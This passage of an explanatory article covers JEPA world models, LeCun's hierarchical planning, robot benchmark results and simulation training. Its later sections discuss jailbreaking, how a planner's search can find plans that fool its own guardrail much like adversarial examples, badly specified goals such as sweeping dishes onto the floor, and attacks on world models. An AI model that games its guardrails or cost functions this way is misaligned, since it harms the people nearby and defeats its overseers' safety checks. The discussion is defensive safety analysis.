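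Meta took on the harder test of video with V-JEPA, released in February 2024, which Meta's *V-JEPA* (2024) describes as an early example of a physical world model. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. According to the summary reprinted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, it reached 77.3% accuracy on Something-Something v2, which tests whether a model can recognise what people are doing with objects in short clips. On Epic-Kitchens-100, filmed by people cooking, it scored 39.7% when given five guesses at what the person would do next. That was a record at the time, but the right action was usually not among the five.

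These scores show that V-JEPA 2's representation keeps a good deal of information about movement. Predicting representations may not be the only way to capture this information, since the systems V-JEPA 2 beat differed from it in data and size as well as method.

### Impossible events

Psychologists test what babies know about physics by showing them something impossible. Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* (2025) describes one test in which an adult hides a glass of water behind a board and then moves the board towards it. Many six-month-olds are surprised if the board keeps going as though the glass were not there. By the age of one, almost all children understand that hidden objects still exist.

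The Decoder's *Well, it looks like Meta's Yann LeCun may have been right* reported that researchers from Meta and the French institutions Gustave Eiffel University and EHESS adapted the idea for V-JEPA. The model takes in a window of 16 frames and predicts the representation of what follows. The researchers slide the window along a video and measure the prediction error at each step. When a thrown ball vanishes in mid-air, the error rises sharply. LeCun said in Zurich that this was the first time he had seen a completely self-supervised system acquire some common sense.

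The bottle example shows why the choice of representation matters. A model that predicts the average landing place, 0, has an error of 1 whenever the bottle falls normally. If the bottle came to rest at 0, the error would be 0, so measured surprise would be lowest for an impossible outcome. A model that predicts only "fallen" has no error for either normal outcome and a large one if the bottle hangs in the air.

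LeWorldModel, a small JEPA world model from March 2026 that uses SIGReg, behaves similarly. According to French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1*, its prediction error spikes when an object jumps instantly from one place to another.

However, a vanishing ball is abrupt as well as impossible, so a model could register it just by predicting smooth motion. A ball that rolled gently uphill would be a stricter test. Esmati and colleagues found that video generators also carry information about which events are possible, so the results are better evidence that models can learn some physics from video than that only a JEPA can.

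### When a JEPA recovers the hidden variables

A more ambitious claim is that a JEPA can find the actual quantities that describe a scene, such as the angles of a robot's joints. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (May 2026) that LeJEPA does this under certain conditions.

They consider a world with *N* hidden variables, *z*. A camera or some other unknown process, *g*, turns these into an observation, *x = g(z)*, and may tangle them up thoroughly. Between one observation and the next, the variables change like this:

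*z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η*

Here *η* is fresh noise from a bell curve, and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the old value persists. Suppose that the hidden variables are independent and follow bell curves, and that training finds the lowest possible prediction error while keeping the representations Gaussian. The theorem then states that

*E(x) = Qz*

where *Q* is a rotation or reflection. The encoder has untangled the observations without ever having had access to *z*.

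The proof splits each number in the representation into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. From one observation to the next, the linear part keeps a correlation of *ρ*, the quadratic part *ρ²* and the cubic part *ρ³*. With *ρ* = 0.9, these correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. The more nonlinearly a feature depends on the hidden variables, the faster it changes and the harder it is to predict. A purely linear feature has an error of 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.20, while one that is half linear and half quadratic has an error of 0.29, so training favours the linear feature.

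Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse, that among worlds with independent variables, unchanging statistics and noise that does not depend on the state, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee. LeCun told the Zurich audience that the theorem did not prove that the method works in every case.

In artificial worlds, the method did what the theorem predicts. With up to 2,048 hidden variables, a linear readout of the representation explained more than 99.9% of their variation. With 4,096, it explained only 66% at a batch size of 256, but 99.9% after the researchers increased the batch size to 1,024.

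Their more revealing test used a simulated robot arm with two joints, which the encoder saw only in pictures. When the joint angles varied at random, as the theorem assumes, the representation recovered 95% of their variation. When the arm was reaching for targets, the overall figure never exceeded 50%, because the arm spent its time in a few useful positions and its joint angles didn't follow a bell curve. The researchers suggest collecting training data from movements that are closer to random. This would be easy in simulation, but a real robot moving its arm at random in a kitchen would break things.

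Even when the theorem applies, a rotation can mix the variables. If the variables are a bottle's position and tilt, one number in the representation might be their sum and another their difference, each divided by √2. A simple readout can separate them, but it needs some labelled examples. *DSReg* (2026), an October follow-up, aims to recover each variable separately, still without reconstructing the image.

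The theorem also doesn't cover the feature of JEPA that LeCun values most, which is that the encoder can drop unpredictable details. It assumes that all the hidden variables are equally predictable and that the representation has exactly enough room for them, so the encoder doesn't need to drop any. The theorem also leaves out actions, so a robot would still have to learn how its movements change the variables.

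### Details that a later task may need

The main objection to LeCun's method is that the training loss contains no information about what a later task will require. An encoder can safely leave out the direction of the fall if the task only requires knowing whether the bottle fell. But the direction matters if an open laptop is to the left of the bottle, and a robot that has to pick the bottle up needs an encoder that registers where it is lying.

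JEPA can cope with part of this. The direction in which the bottle falls is unpredictable only at the moment of the fall. Afterwards the bottle stays where it is, so its position is easy to predict in every later pair of frames. The terms that prevent collapse also push the encoder to keep as much varied information as it can. For both reasons, the encoder is more likely to keep the position than the simple example with "fallen" suggests.

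But training favours features that persist from frame to frame, whether or not they are important. In the setting of the theorem, a feature whose correlation from one frame to the next is *ρ* adds 2(1 − *ρ*) to the prediction error. The bottle's position might have a correlation of 0.99, which adds 0.02. The random trembling of leaves has a correlation of about 0 and adds about 2. A spark in a machine that lasts for one frame and comes without warning adds as much as the leaves, although an engineer monitoring the machine would want to know about it.

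LeWorldModel may already ignore details that a robot would need. In an informal demonstration by pavankumart18, its prediction error rose when an object teleported but not when an object changed colour. The demonstration presents this as proof that the model learned physics rather than pixels. It could equally be a weakness, because a robot with such a model might be unable to pick out a blue cup from cups of other colours.

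Predicting pixels has a related weakness. A ball that covers 100 pixels in a million-pixel image is 0.01% of the picture, so a network can miss it completely and still have a low error. Training on pixels does at least reward a model for keeping the ball's colour, but neither pixel loss nor the loss on abstract representations measures what a user will care about.

LeCun proposes training a small extra network for each task on top of the representation. He said in Zurich that this would take very few examples, because the network has little to learn. But the network can use only the information that the encoder has kept. V-JEPA 2.1 is designed to keep more. It trains on the visible parts of a video as well as the hidden ones, according to French Tech Journal, and its representation also carries information about depth.

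Klindt and colleagues mention another approach, in which the model has to infer the action that came between two successive representations. This prevents collapse, because identical representations would contain no information about the action. It also encourages the encoder to keep information about things the robot can affect, such as the position of a cup, but not about things the robot cannot affect, such as a child running towards the table.

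## Planning with a learned model, and LeCun's claim that it is safer

LeCun wants world models mainly for planning, in which a machine compares possible actions before taking one. He also argues that such a machine would be safer than an LLM because engineers could build safety rules into the comparison.

### The planning loop

Suppose a robot has to move a cup from a table to a shelf, and its goal is a photograph of the cup on the shelf. Here *s* stands for a representation of the scene rather than its full state. The robot plans like this:

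1. An encoder turns the camera image into a representation, *s₀*.
2. The planner proposes a sequence of actions, *a₀, a₁, a₂* and so on.
3. The world model predicts the result of each action in turn, *sₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ)*.
4. The planner scores the predicted sequence.
5. It changes the actions to improve the score, repeating steps 3 and 4 many times.
6. The robot carries out only the first action, takes a new image and starts again.

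Engineers call this model predictive control. The score is a total cost, which the planner tries to make as small as possible:

*J = Σₜ [C(sₜ) + G(sₜ)]*

*C* is the task cost, such as the distance between the predicted representation and that of the goal photograph. *G* is the guardrail cost, which should be high whenever the robot is about to do harm. In the slides for his Brown lecture, LeCun applies guardrail costs at every step and the task cost only to the final state. This is the same formula with *C* set to zero until the end.

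A common way to improve the actions is the cross-entropy method. The planner tries many random action sequences, keeps the best few, draws new sequences that resemble them, and repeats. The planner can also use calculus to find how a small change in each action would change the cost.

A policy instead maps the image and the goal to a movement in a single pass through a network, usually one trained to imitate people. In his slides, LeCun calls this "System 1" and planning "System 2", after the psychologists' terms for fast and slow thinking, and he puts today's LLM-based agents in System 1. In Zurich he said that searching for an answer is "intrinsically more powerful computationally" than passing the input through a fixed number of layers. A planner can also take on a new task without retraining, because only *C* has to change. But a policy is much faster, and LeCun accepts that one may be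 enough for a familiar movement such as standing up from a chair.

### V-JEPA 2-AC in two laboratories

Meta tried this loop on real robots in 2025, while LeCun still worked there. Its researchers left the V-JEPA 2 video encoder unchanged and trained a predictor that also takes a robot's movements as input. They called the resulting model V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". It learned from less than 62 hours of robot video, and the researchers ran it on Franka robot arms in two laboratories without collecting any training data in either, according to the summary reprinted in Language Log.

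Both arms reached a target position every time. Over ten attempts in each laboratory, they picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80% of the time, and a box 65% of the time. Octo, a policy that Meta's team had trained further on the same collection of robot recordings, succeeded 15% and 10% of the time. But the researchers helped V-JEPA 2-AC by giving it two photographs besides the goal photograph, one showing the gripper holding the object and the other showing the object near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

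The experiment supports LeCun's argument that predicting representations takes less computation than predicting video. To choose each action, V-JEPA 2-AC compared 8,000 candidates in 16 seconds. The researchers also planned with a version of Nvidia's video generator Cosmos, which took four minutes to compare 800 candidates, or 150 times as long per candidate. The robot using Cosmos never completed the pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2-AC was still slow for kitchen work, since moving one cup took 18 steps and therefore nearly five minutes of planning.

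### How errors grow

A planner that looks several steps ahead has to feed each prediction back into the world model to get the next one, so mistakes accumulate. Suppose the model adds an error of 0.01 at each step, and the error already present grows by a factor of 1.2:

*eₙ₊₁ = 1.2 eₙ + 0.01*

Starting from zero, the total after *n* steps is

*eₙ = 0.01 × (1.2ⁿ − 1) / 0.2*

The error is 0.07 after 5 steps, 0.26 after 10 and about 4.7 after 25. Without the amplification, it would be 0.25 after 25 steps. The amplification factor depends on the task. A small error in the position of a cup hardly matters in the middle of a table, but near the edge it can determine whether the cup falls.

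Taking a new image after each action keeps the robot from carrying out a whole plan based on a bad prediction. It doesn't make the later steps of the plan more accurate, and some tasks depend on those steps. To move a cup, the arm must first go to the cup, which may take the arm further from its position in the goal photograph. A planner that looks only one or two steps ahead will reject that movement because it leads away from the goal.

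Better predictions would not fully solve this. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a planner on 16 simulated manipulation tasks, using V-JEPA 2.1 as the encoder. The planner worked only when the target was close to the end of the sequence it predicted. Planning still failed for targets beyond its five-step horizon when the researchers replaced the learned predictor with the simulator itself, which makes no errors. A longer horizon would bring more targets within range, but it would let errors grow and give the planner many more sequences to search. With ten choices at each step, extending the horizon from five steps to 25 raises the number of possible sequences from 100,000 to 10²⁵.

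### From New York to Paris

LeCun's answer is to plan at several levels of detail. He told his Zurich audience to imagine him in his office at New York University, wanting to be in Paris the next day. He cannot plan the trip as a series of 10-millisecond muscle movements, because a 12-hour journey contains more than four million of them and he does not know how long he will wait for a taxi.

He can, however, plan two steps, getting to the airport and catching a plane. Getting to the airport then becomes the goal of a more detailed plan to go down to the street and find a taxi. Going down to the street means walking to the lift and pressing the button, and so on until each action is simple enough to do without planning. The top level needs a world model that can predict "an hour or so in a taxi will get me to the airport" but can ignore the traffic lights.

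LeCun called hierarchical planning "an unsolved problem" and recommended it to doctoral students as "completely open", though he had already co-authored a partial solution. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, posted in April 2026, added a second predictor to V-JEPA 2-AC. This predictor, trained on video clips up to four seconds long, takes in a summary of a series of movements and predicts the representation at the end of the series. The upper planner uses it to find a route to the goal photograph, and the lower planner then works out the movements to reach the first stop on that route.

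The researchers trained both predictors on about 130 hours of robot video and tested them on a Franka arm. This time they did not supply intermediate photographs.

| System | Form of the goal | Cup | Box | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC, one level | Photograph | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, two levels | Photograph | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Octo, a policy | Photograph | 0% | 0% | 43% |
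| π₀-FAST-DROID, a policy | Words | 52% | 18% | Not reported |
| π₀.₅-DROID, a policy | Words | 68% | 36% | Not reported |

The one-level planner could not pick and place anything without help. Adding a second level mostly made up for the missing photographs, with success rates of 70% on the cup and 60% on the box, close to the 80% and 65% that V-JEPA 2-AC had achieved with photographs. The two-level planner beat the best policy on the cup by only one success, 35 out of 50 against 34, but the difference on the box was larger, 30 against 18. The 50 attempts were not fully independent, because the robot tried each of ten arrangements five times and usually got the same result each time. But the two-level planner used about 77 times less training data than the policies that took instructions in words.

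It also did better on long simulated tasks. In Push-T, a small disc has to push a T-shaped block into position. When the goal was 25 time steps away, adding a second level to a planner called DINO-WM raised its success rate from 84% to 89%. At 75 steps, the rate rose from 17% to 61%. Every method tested in the paper did worse as the tasks got longer.

In October, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) came closer to what LeCun had described. It learns a separate representation for each level, whereas the April system used the same one at both. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze. The upper levels kept the robot's position and dropped the pose of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead. A one-level planner succeeded 18% of the time, a two-level planner 39%, and a three-level planner 73%, with less computation than the one-level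 planner. A fourth level reduced the rate to 63%.

Part of the gain came from a better measure of distance. At the lowest level, most places in the maze looked about equally far from the goal, so the planner could not use distance to measure its progress. At the upper levels, distance fell steadily along the corridors toward the goal. When the researchers kept a one-level planner but measured distance in an upper level's representation, its success rate in the maze rose to as much as 31%.

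H-JEPA has shown this only in simulation. For real robots, Zhang and colleagues compared its plans with recordings of people operating an arm, and they name a test on a physical robot as a next step. In their main experiments, each level's steps are also only twice as long as those of the level below. At that rate, going from a 10-millisecond movement to an hour-long taxi ride would take 19 levels above the lowest. Longer steps would reduce that number, but nobody has shown that a machine can learn the whole hierarchy for a trip like LeCun's. His word "unsolved" is still fair for plans that last hours, although his colleagues have made good progress on plans that last seconds.

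### Small models and changed colours

Some newer planners are tiny. The world model in *LeWorldModel* (2026) has 15 million parameters, and researchers can train it from scratch on a single graphics chip. It plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large, previously trained encoders.

In late May 2026, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun, compared it with other systems in *stable-worldmodel*. They trained the systems on the same recordings of experts for each task, and included a policy that learned by imitation.

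| System | Push-T | Moving a cube |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, a small planner | 94% | 72% |
| DINO-WM, a planner with a large encoder | 92% | 86% |
| PLDM, a small planner | 78% | 62% |
| Goal-conditioned imitation, a policy | 75% | 84% |

Planning clearly outperformed the policy on Push-T. On the cube task, the policy beat both small planners and nearly matched DINO-WM, so the comparison does not support LeCun's view that planning is better in general.

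All the models did worse in the paper's other tests. In a separate Push-T test with a lower baseline, LeWorldModel succeeded in 50.8% of attempts under normal conditions. Its success rate fell to 6% when Maes and colleagues changed the background colour, and to 12% when they changed either the disc's colour or the block's shape. PLDM's success rate fell similarly. DINO-WM's was more stable when the disc or block changed colour, but it had started at only 20%. A person would hardly notice such changes, which have nothing to do with how a block moves when pushed.

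Prediction error was also a poor guide to whether a plan would work, since successful and failed plans had similar ranges of error, even in unfamiliar scenes. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in October, and found that both prediction and planning were much worse where training data was sparse. A developer therefore cannot check a planner just by confirming that its world model predicts the next step well.

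LeCun's supporters can point to better results from encoders trained on large amounts of video. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) attached the same small predictor to several such encoders and used them to plan simulated robot tasks with corrupted or partly hidden images. V-JEPA 2.1 completed 83 of 180 attempts, VideoPrism completed 12, and VideoMAEv2, which learned by filling in missing pixels, completed one. This is good evidence for predicting representations, but V-JEPA 2.1 still failed more than half the time when its view was poor, which is too often for a robot in a home.

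### A model that adapts while it plans

Robots will always meet conditions that their training did not cover. The lighting may change, for example, or an object may weigh less than expected (NYU CDS, *The CDS Monthly Research Feature*, 2026). In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) let the world model learn from each unexpected result. LeCun is again a co-author.

After every action, AdaJEPA compares the representation it predicted with that of the new image. It makes one small adjustment to the last layers of the encoder and predictor before planning again. In the researchers' timing tests, the update added only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning.

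Adaptation helped most when the model had little training data. A model trained on 1,000 recordings of one block shape succeeded in 28.1% of attempts with that shape without adapting, and in 60.8% when it could adapt. A model trained on 16 times as many recordings, but unable to adapt, succeeded in 43.5%. In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, adaptation raised the success rate from 53.3% to 66.0%, or to 78.7% when the researchers adjusted the first layer of the predictor instead of the last.

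AdaJEPA was less successful when the block or its target turned red, probably because the model used colour to tell them apart. It also goes back to the original model at the start of each attempt, so it keeps nothing it learned from earlier ones. All the tests were in simulation. A follow-up in October, *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026), proposed choosing the adjustments to suit the robot's task, since a model can get better at predicting without getting better at planning.

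AdaJEPA and H-JEPA both list AMI Labs as an affiliation. According to French Tech Journal, AMI Labs has also published LpWorldModel, which makes representations sparse so that the predictor can be simpler, and LeVJEPA, a simplified way to learn from video. The same site credits AMI Labs with the 70% success rate on the Franka arm, but the paper reporting that result describes work done at Meta and does not list AMI Labs. In early June, AMI Labs had no product and a team of about a dozen people, according to Tech Times. Its published evidence so far consists of research papers, mostly about simulated tasks.

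### "You can't jailbreak a system like this"

*Jailbreaking* a chatbot means getting it to do something its developers trained it to refuse, often with a cleverly worded request. LeCun said in Zurich that fine-tuning, or further training, is the only way to make an LLM safe, and that there is always a way to break it. He said a planner with guardrails "can do nothing but optimize the guardrail objectives and the task objective", and concluded that people could not jailbreak it and that it would be "intrinsically safe". He had made the same argument in Paris in February 2025, when he called for systems that are safe "by design".

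LeCun's claim is partly right, because a planner checks every plan against the guardrail, whatever the user has asked for. Engineers can add a rule without retraining the world model, and they can look up the guardrail's score for any plan the machine chose. The effects of an LLM's safety training are spread over billions of parameters, which makes them much harder to inspect.

Some rules can even be absolute, because they restrict the action itself. For example, Meta's team limited each movement of V-JEPA 2-AC to about 13 centimetres by excluding longer ones from the planner's options. A rule such as "do not hit anyone" restricts what the action will cause, so it depends on the world model's prediction and on a guardrail that can detect the harm.

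Minimising a cost is also different from obeying a rule. Suppose a robot can reach across a child to get a cup or go round. Going round has a task cost of 5 and a guardrail cost of 0, for a total of 5. Reaching across has a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 3, for a total of 4. A planner that minimises the total cost, as LeCun describes, would therefore choose to reach across the child.

Engineers can prevent this by giving the guardrail more weight. If they multiply its cost by ten, reaching across has a cost of 31 and the robot goes round. They can also reject any plan whose guardrail cost is above a limit, but then the robot needs something safe to do when every plan is rejected. Both solutions are standard in control engineering, but they work only if the guardrail gives harmful plans a high cost.

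### Stating a rule in representation space

After the Zurich talk, an audience member asked how an engineer could give LeCun's planner a constraint such as not bumping into a wall. Engineers like model predictive control because they can write down constraints in ordinary three-dimensional space, but LeCun's planner works with representations.

LeCun replied that each constraint would need "a very small head", one of the small extra networks that he proposes adding for each task. Here it would output the guardrail cost. In its simplest form it would be

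*G(s) = max(0, w·s − b)*

where training sets the weights *w* and the threshold *b*. The cost is zero until the weighted sum of the numbers in the representation passes the threshold. For a head that measures whether a door is open, LeCun suggested that two training examples would be enough.

Two experiments show that an encoder may keep little of the information such a head needs. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes a JEPA world model trained on scenes in which a small pusher occasionally touched one of several objects. The researchers could not recover the position of the pusher or the objects from the model's representation. A guardrail against collisions would have been useless there, however many examples it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with real robot video, where the encoder kept the background and dropped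 the robot.

Both teams fixed their models by also training them to infer the action taken between two images, the approach that Klindt and colleagues mention. This training still does little to make the encoder track a person who walks into the scene. In one H-JEPA experiment, a second object moved independently of the robot, and its position became harder to recover at each higher level. LeCun's slides place guardrails at more than one level, so a lower level could still detect such an object, but only over the short period it plans for.

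A few examples may be enough to train a head, but showing that it is reliable takes many more. To be 95% confident that a guardrail misses fewer than 1% of harmful situations, an engineer would have to test it on 299 of them, chosen at random, without a miss. For a limit of one in a million, the test would need about three million situations. Nobody can collect that many recordings of robots injuring people, so most of the tests would have to be in simulation.

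### How a search finds the guardrail's mistakes

A miss rate of 1% sounds low, but a planner considers a great many plans. If 100 of them are harmful and the guardrail misses each with a probability of 1%, the probability that at least one gets through is

*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63*

With 1,000 harmful plans it is more than 99.99%. This assumes that the misses are independent. In practice, a guardrail that misses one plan will probably miss similar ones, which raises the chance that it stops every harmful plan but also means that the plans it misses get through in groups.

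A harmful plan that the guardrail misses often has an advantage over the safe ones. The route across the child, for example, is shorter than the route around, so it has the lowest total cost if the guardrail misses the danger. The planner then concentrates its search on similar plans. A planner that uses calculus can also adjust the actions in whatever direction lowers the guardrail's output, whether or not the danger decreases. Researchers use much the same procedure to create *adversarial examples*, inputs designed to fool a network. The machine can therefore find plans that fool its own guardrail even without a malicious user.

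Something similar already happens with task costs. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tracked the cross-entropy method as it refined its plans on two tasks. The world model's predicted cost kept falling, while the true cost, measured in the simulator, stopped falling or rose. The planner had found weaknesses in the model rather than better plans. A guardrail head that uses the same predictions would be vulnerable to the same problem. The paper offers a check for such plans. It also credits another method, ACID, with gains on four world models from adding an error term to the planning cost.

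Errors in the world model can also make a perfect guardrail fail, because the guardrail scores the predicted future, not the real one. In the earlier example of growing errors, the total error passes 0.1 at the seventh step, so a robot that keeps a safety margin of 0.1 from people is protected for only six steps. Replanning helps if the robot can still stop, but a heavy arm moving at speed may not be able to. Predictions are also worst where training data is scarce, and recordings of accidents are among the scarcest data.

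Adaptation may help, but AdaJEPA adjusts the encoder as it runs, so a guardrail trained on the original representations would have to work with slightly different ones. Wang and colleagues found that a decoder trained on the original representations could still turn the adapted model's predictions into pictures, which suggests that the change is small. But in some of those pictures a red block came out grey, as it had been in training, and an unfamiliar shape came out as a familiar one. A guardrail could likewise mistake an unfamiliar hazard for something familiar.

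### Badly specified goals

A planner chooses actions that minimize its costs, which may not be the actions people wanted. Suppose the task cost for clearing a table measures only how many dishes are on it. Sweeping them onto the floor would reduce that cost to zero. The designers could add a guardrail against breaking dishes, but the robot might then put them on a hot stove. Each guardrail blocks one kind of harm, so the designers have to think of every kind beforehand.

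Malicious users are also a risk. The team that studied small moving objects added a head that turns a written instruction into a goal for the planner. Such a head lets people instruct a robot in words, as they do a chatbot, so a malicious user could describe a harmful task that no guardrail covers. The planner would follow all its rules, but the result would be much like a jailbreak.

Attackers could also target the world model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, calls it "a potentially high-leverage attack surface" because an agent acts on what the model predicts. If a new background colour can ruin a planner's performance by accident, an attacker who chooses the colours deliberately might do more damage.

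### Tests on computer-using agents

The closest tests of LeCun's idea have used agents that operate computers, with an LLM as the world model, and their results are mixed. *SafePred* (2026) added a guardrail that predicts the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. The guardrail detected long-term risks better than guardrails that only react to the present situation, and it made the agents safer. Its failures came from poor reasoning about consequences and gaps in the safety policy people had given it.

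In November, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more heavily on such predictions did not steadily improve safety. Applying them most strictly gave useful protection in some cases, but the benefit varied between models and environments. Doing so could also stop agents from finishing their tasks, and it took much more computation.

These experiments contradict LeCun's statement that fine-tuning is the only way to make an LLM safe, since *SafePred* put its guardrail outside the model it was protecting. *Agentic World Modeling* describes a similar system, SafeDream, which uses a small world model to predict where a conversation is heading and flags a jailbreak before the chatbot complies. Developers can therefore use predictive guardrails without giving up LLMs. The experiments do not test a JEPA planner, which might predict physical events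 better than an LLM predicts the effects of a mouse click, but LeCun's planners would still need guardrails that recognise harm reliably.

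## Training and testing robots in generated simulations

Companies that train language models can start with text from the internet, but robotics companies have to make most of their data by running robots. Yunzhu Li, a robotics researcher at Columbia University, told Robotics & Automation News (2026) that every real-world experiment is slow, expensive and limited by hardware, safety and the work of setting it up. Fei-Fei Li and LeCun both want robots to need less of this data. She wants them to practise in simulated copies of real places, while he wants them to learn most of what they need by watching.

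### Learning by imitation

The dominant method today is to train a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and an instruction directly to movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google took an LLM that could also process images and trained it to output robot movements.

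Training data usually comes from *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot by remote control. A computer records each camera image *oₜ*, the instruction *g* and the person's movement *aₜ*, and the network learns to copy the person. In a simple version, training reduces

*L = Σₜ ‖π(oₜ, g) − aₜ‖²*

where *π(oₜ, g)* is the movement the network would make. This is called *imitation learning*, and it does not require the network to predict what a movement will do.

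A VLA can combine knowledge from the web with skills learned from human demonstrations. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Nvidia researchers, gives the example of a robot told to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift. The robot can do it because the model learned what she looks like from the web and how to move objects from the demonstrations. But the robot will fail to untie a shoelace if no demonstration included that skill.

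A robot that copies demonstrations can also drift into situations that none of them covered. If it has a 1% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each step, its chance of finishing a 200-step task is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Developers can collect demonstrations of recoveries, but that takes more teleoperation, and the number of robots and skilled operators limits how much they can do. As anneliesgamble points out, a policy trained on one arm needs a lot of adaptation to work on another. Some companies collect data without robots. Generalist has trained on roughly 500,000 hours of everyday tasks recorded by people wearing sensors, which would take one person 250 years at 2,000 working hours a year.

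The method has nevertheless improved quickly. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), the startup Physical Intelligence reported that its π₀.₇ model folded clothes with two industrial arms it had previously used only for other tasks, although all its folding demonstrations came from much smaller, hobby-grade robots. Customers still have to supply their own recordings to adapt the company's models. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), the company offers to handle the computing for them.

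General-purpose LLMs have since overtaken models designed specifically for robots on one prominent ranking. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 second on 23 November. On five benchmarks, the best system can now do 43% of the tasks in at least four out of five attempts, up from 25% three months earlier. The share had risen from 17% to 25% over the whole previous year. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

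These rankings are awkward for LeCun, who has dismissed LLMs as useless for signals from video or industrial sensors. They show that models derived from chatbots can control robots, and do so better than the alternatives on these benchmarks. They do not refute his claim that text alone is insufficient, because the leading models also train on images. Fei-Fei Li has been more welcoming. At a conference in November, she predicted that robots driven by LLMs and vision-language models would become increasingly important, though she said system-level problems remained, according to 凤凰网科技's *苏姿丰称AMD已组建机器人研究团队，预计物理AI市场规模或达数千亿美元* (2026).

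### The teenage driver

LeCun objects that people do not learn this way. He says a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while car companies have millions of hours of recordings and still cannot make a car that can drive itself everywhere. He thinks machines lack something that more demonstrations will not provide.

One reply is that the teenager has been learning for 17 years. LeCun estimates that a child has been awake for 16,000 hours by the age of four, or 4,000 hours a year. At that rate, a 17-year-old has had 68,000 hours of experience, and the driving lessons are only 0.03% of that.

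A company with a million hours of recordings has 50,000 times as much data as the teenager gets from 20 hours of lessons, but only about 15 times as much as the teenager gets from a whole waking life. The teenager also inherits a brain shaped by evolution, and nobody knows how many hours of data that is equivalent to. Passing a driving test is also a lower standard than driving millions of miles without a serious accident, which is roughly what the public expects of a driverless car.

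LeCun could accept most of this, because he bases his argument for world models on the earlier experience. A learner driver already knows, without trying it, that a car going too fast will leave the road on a bend. LeCun wants machines to learn such things from ordinary video so that they need only a little practice with a particular body, which is how V-JEPA 2-AC was trained.

But the data-hungry approach has had some success with self-driving cars. World Labs notes that some of the most successful ones, which operate under limited conditions, use models trained on both real driving and simulation. Fei-Fei Li wants to do the same for robots that handle objects, which is harder because they have to make the kind of physical contact that cars are meant to avoid.

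### A wet cup and the sim-to-real gap

A simulated robot can drop a thousand cups without breaking a real one, and a computer can run many copies of the robot at once. But a policy that works in simulation may fail on the real robot, a problem called the *sim-to-real gap*.

Friction is a good example. If a robot holds a cup between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least

*F = W / 2μ*

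where *W* is the cup's weight and *μ* is the coefficient of friction. A cup weighing 3 newtons (about 300 grams) needs 3 newtons from each finger if *μ* is 0.5. Suppose a robot practises only with that value and learns to press with 4 newtons. It never drops a cup in simulation. If the real cup is wet and *μ* is 0.25, the fingers need 6 newtons, so the robot drops it every time.

The standard remedy is *domain randomization*, which means varying the simulation. Engineers draw a new friction value for each attempt, say between 0.2 and 0.8, and train the policy to succeed across the whole range. The slipperiest cup in that range needs a grip of 7.5 newtons. A robot that always pressed that hard would hold every cup but might crush one made of paper. With a touch sensor, it could learn to start gently and tighten its grip when the cup begins to slip.

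If engineers choose too narrow a range of friction, it may not include the real cup's, and if they choose too wide a range, the robot may learn to be clumsy and cautious. Varying the friction also doesn't prepare the robot for differences in properties the engineers forgot to vary. If every simulated cup is rigid, for example, the robot gets no practice with soft ones.

Yunzhu Li uses the example of a rock to explain why this matters more for handling objects than for walking. A walking robot that kicks a rock and stays upright can ignore where the rock goes, but a robot that has to place the rock needs to know how it will move and turn. He told Robotics & Automation News that a simulation still "does not have to be perfect" if it captures what matters for the robot's decisions. He pointed to aircraft, drones and robot dogs, whose makers relied on approximate simulations. Engineers mostly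 had to model the machine in those cases, though, while for a kitchen robot they also have to model the kitchen.

### SceniX joins World Labs

Yunzhu Li co-founded SceniX to produce simulations of that kind. World Labs (2026) announced on 21 July that it had bought the company. Yunzhu Li and Fei-Fei Li discussed the deal with the investor Martin Casado in *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026), and 钛媒体 published a Chinese transcript, *World Labs收购SceniX后，李飞飞与李昀烛揭秘具身智能终局*.

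SceniX had started as a World Labs customer, signing up for Marble around the end of 2025. Fei-Fei Li did not know whose account it was until she phoned Yunzhu Li, who had done postdoctoral research with her at Stanford, and was surprised to learn that SceniX was his startup. The company had expertise in robots and in simulating physics, but little in generating scenes or reconstructing them from a few photographs, which World Labs specialised in. Yunzhu Li said that reconstructing a real environment was still rather expensive, and that he hoped Marble and World Labs' other models would make it cheaper.

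The purchase also filled a gap in World Labs' products, because SceniX worked on the physics that Marble's scenes lack.

### From a real task to a simulation and back

A week after announcing the purchase, World Labs published the first results of SceniX's system. It calls the method "real-to-sim-to-real", or R2S2R. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a process with roughly these steps:

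1. *Capture.* The team records a real task, including the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task.
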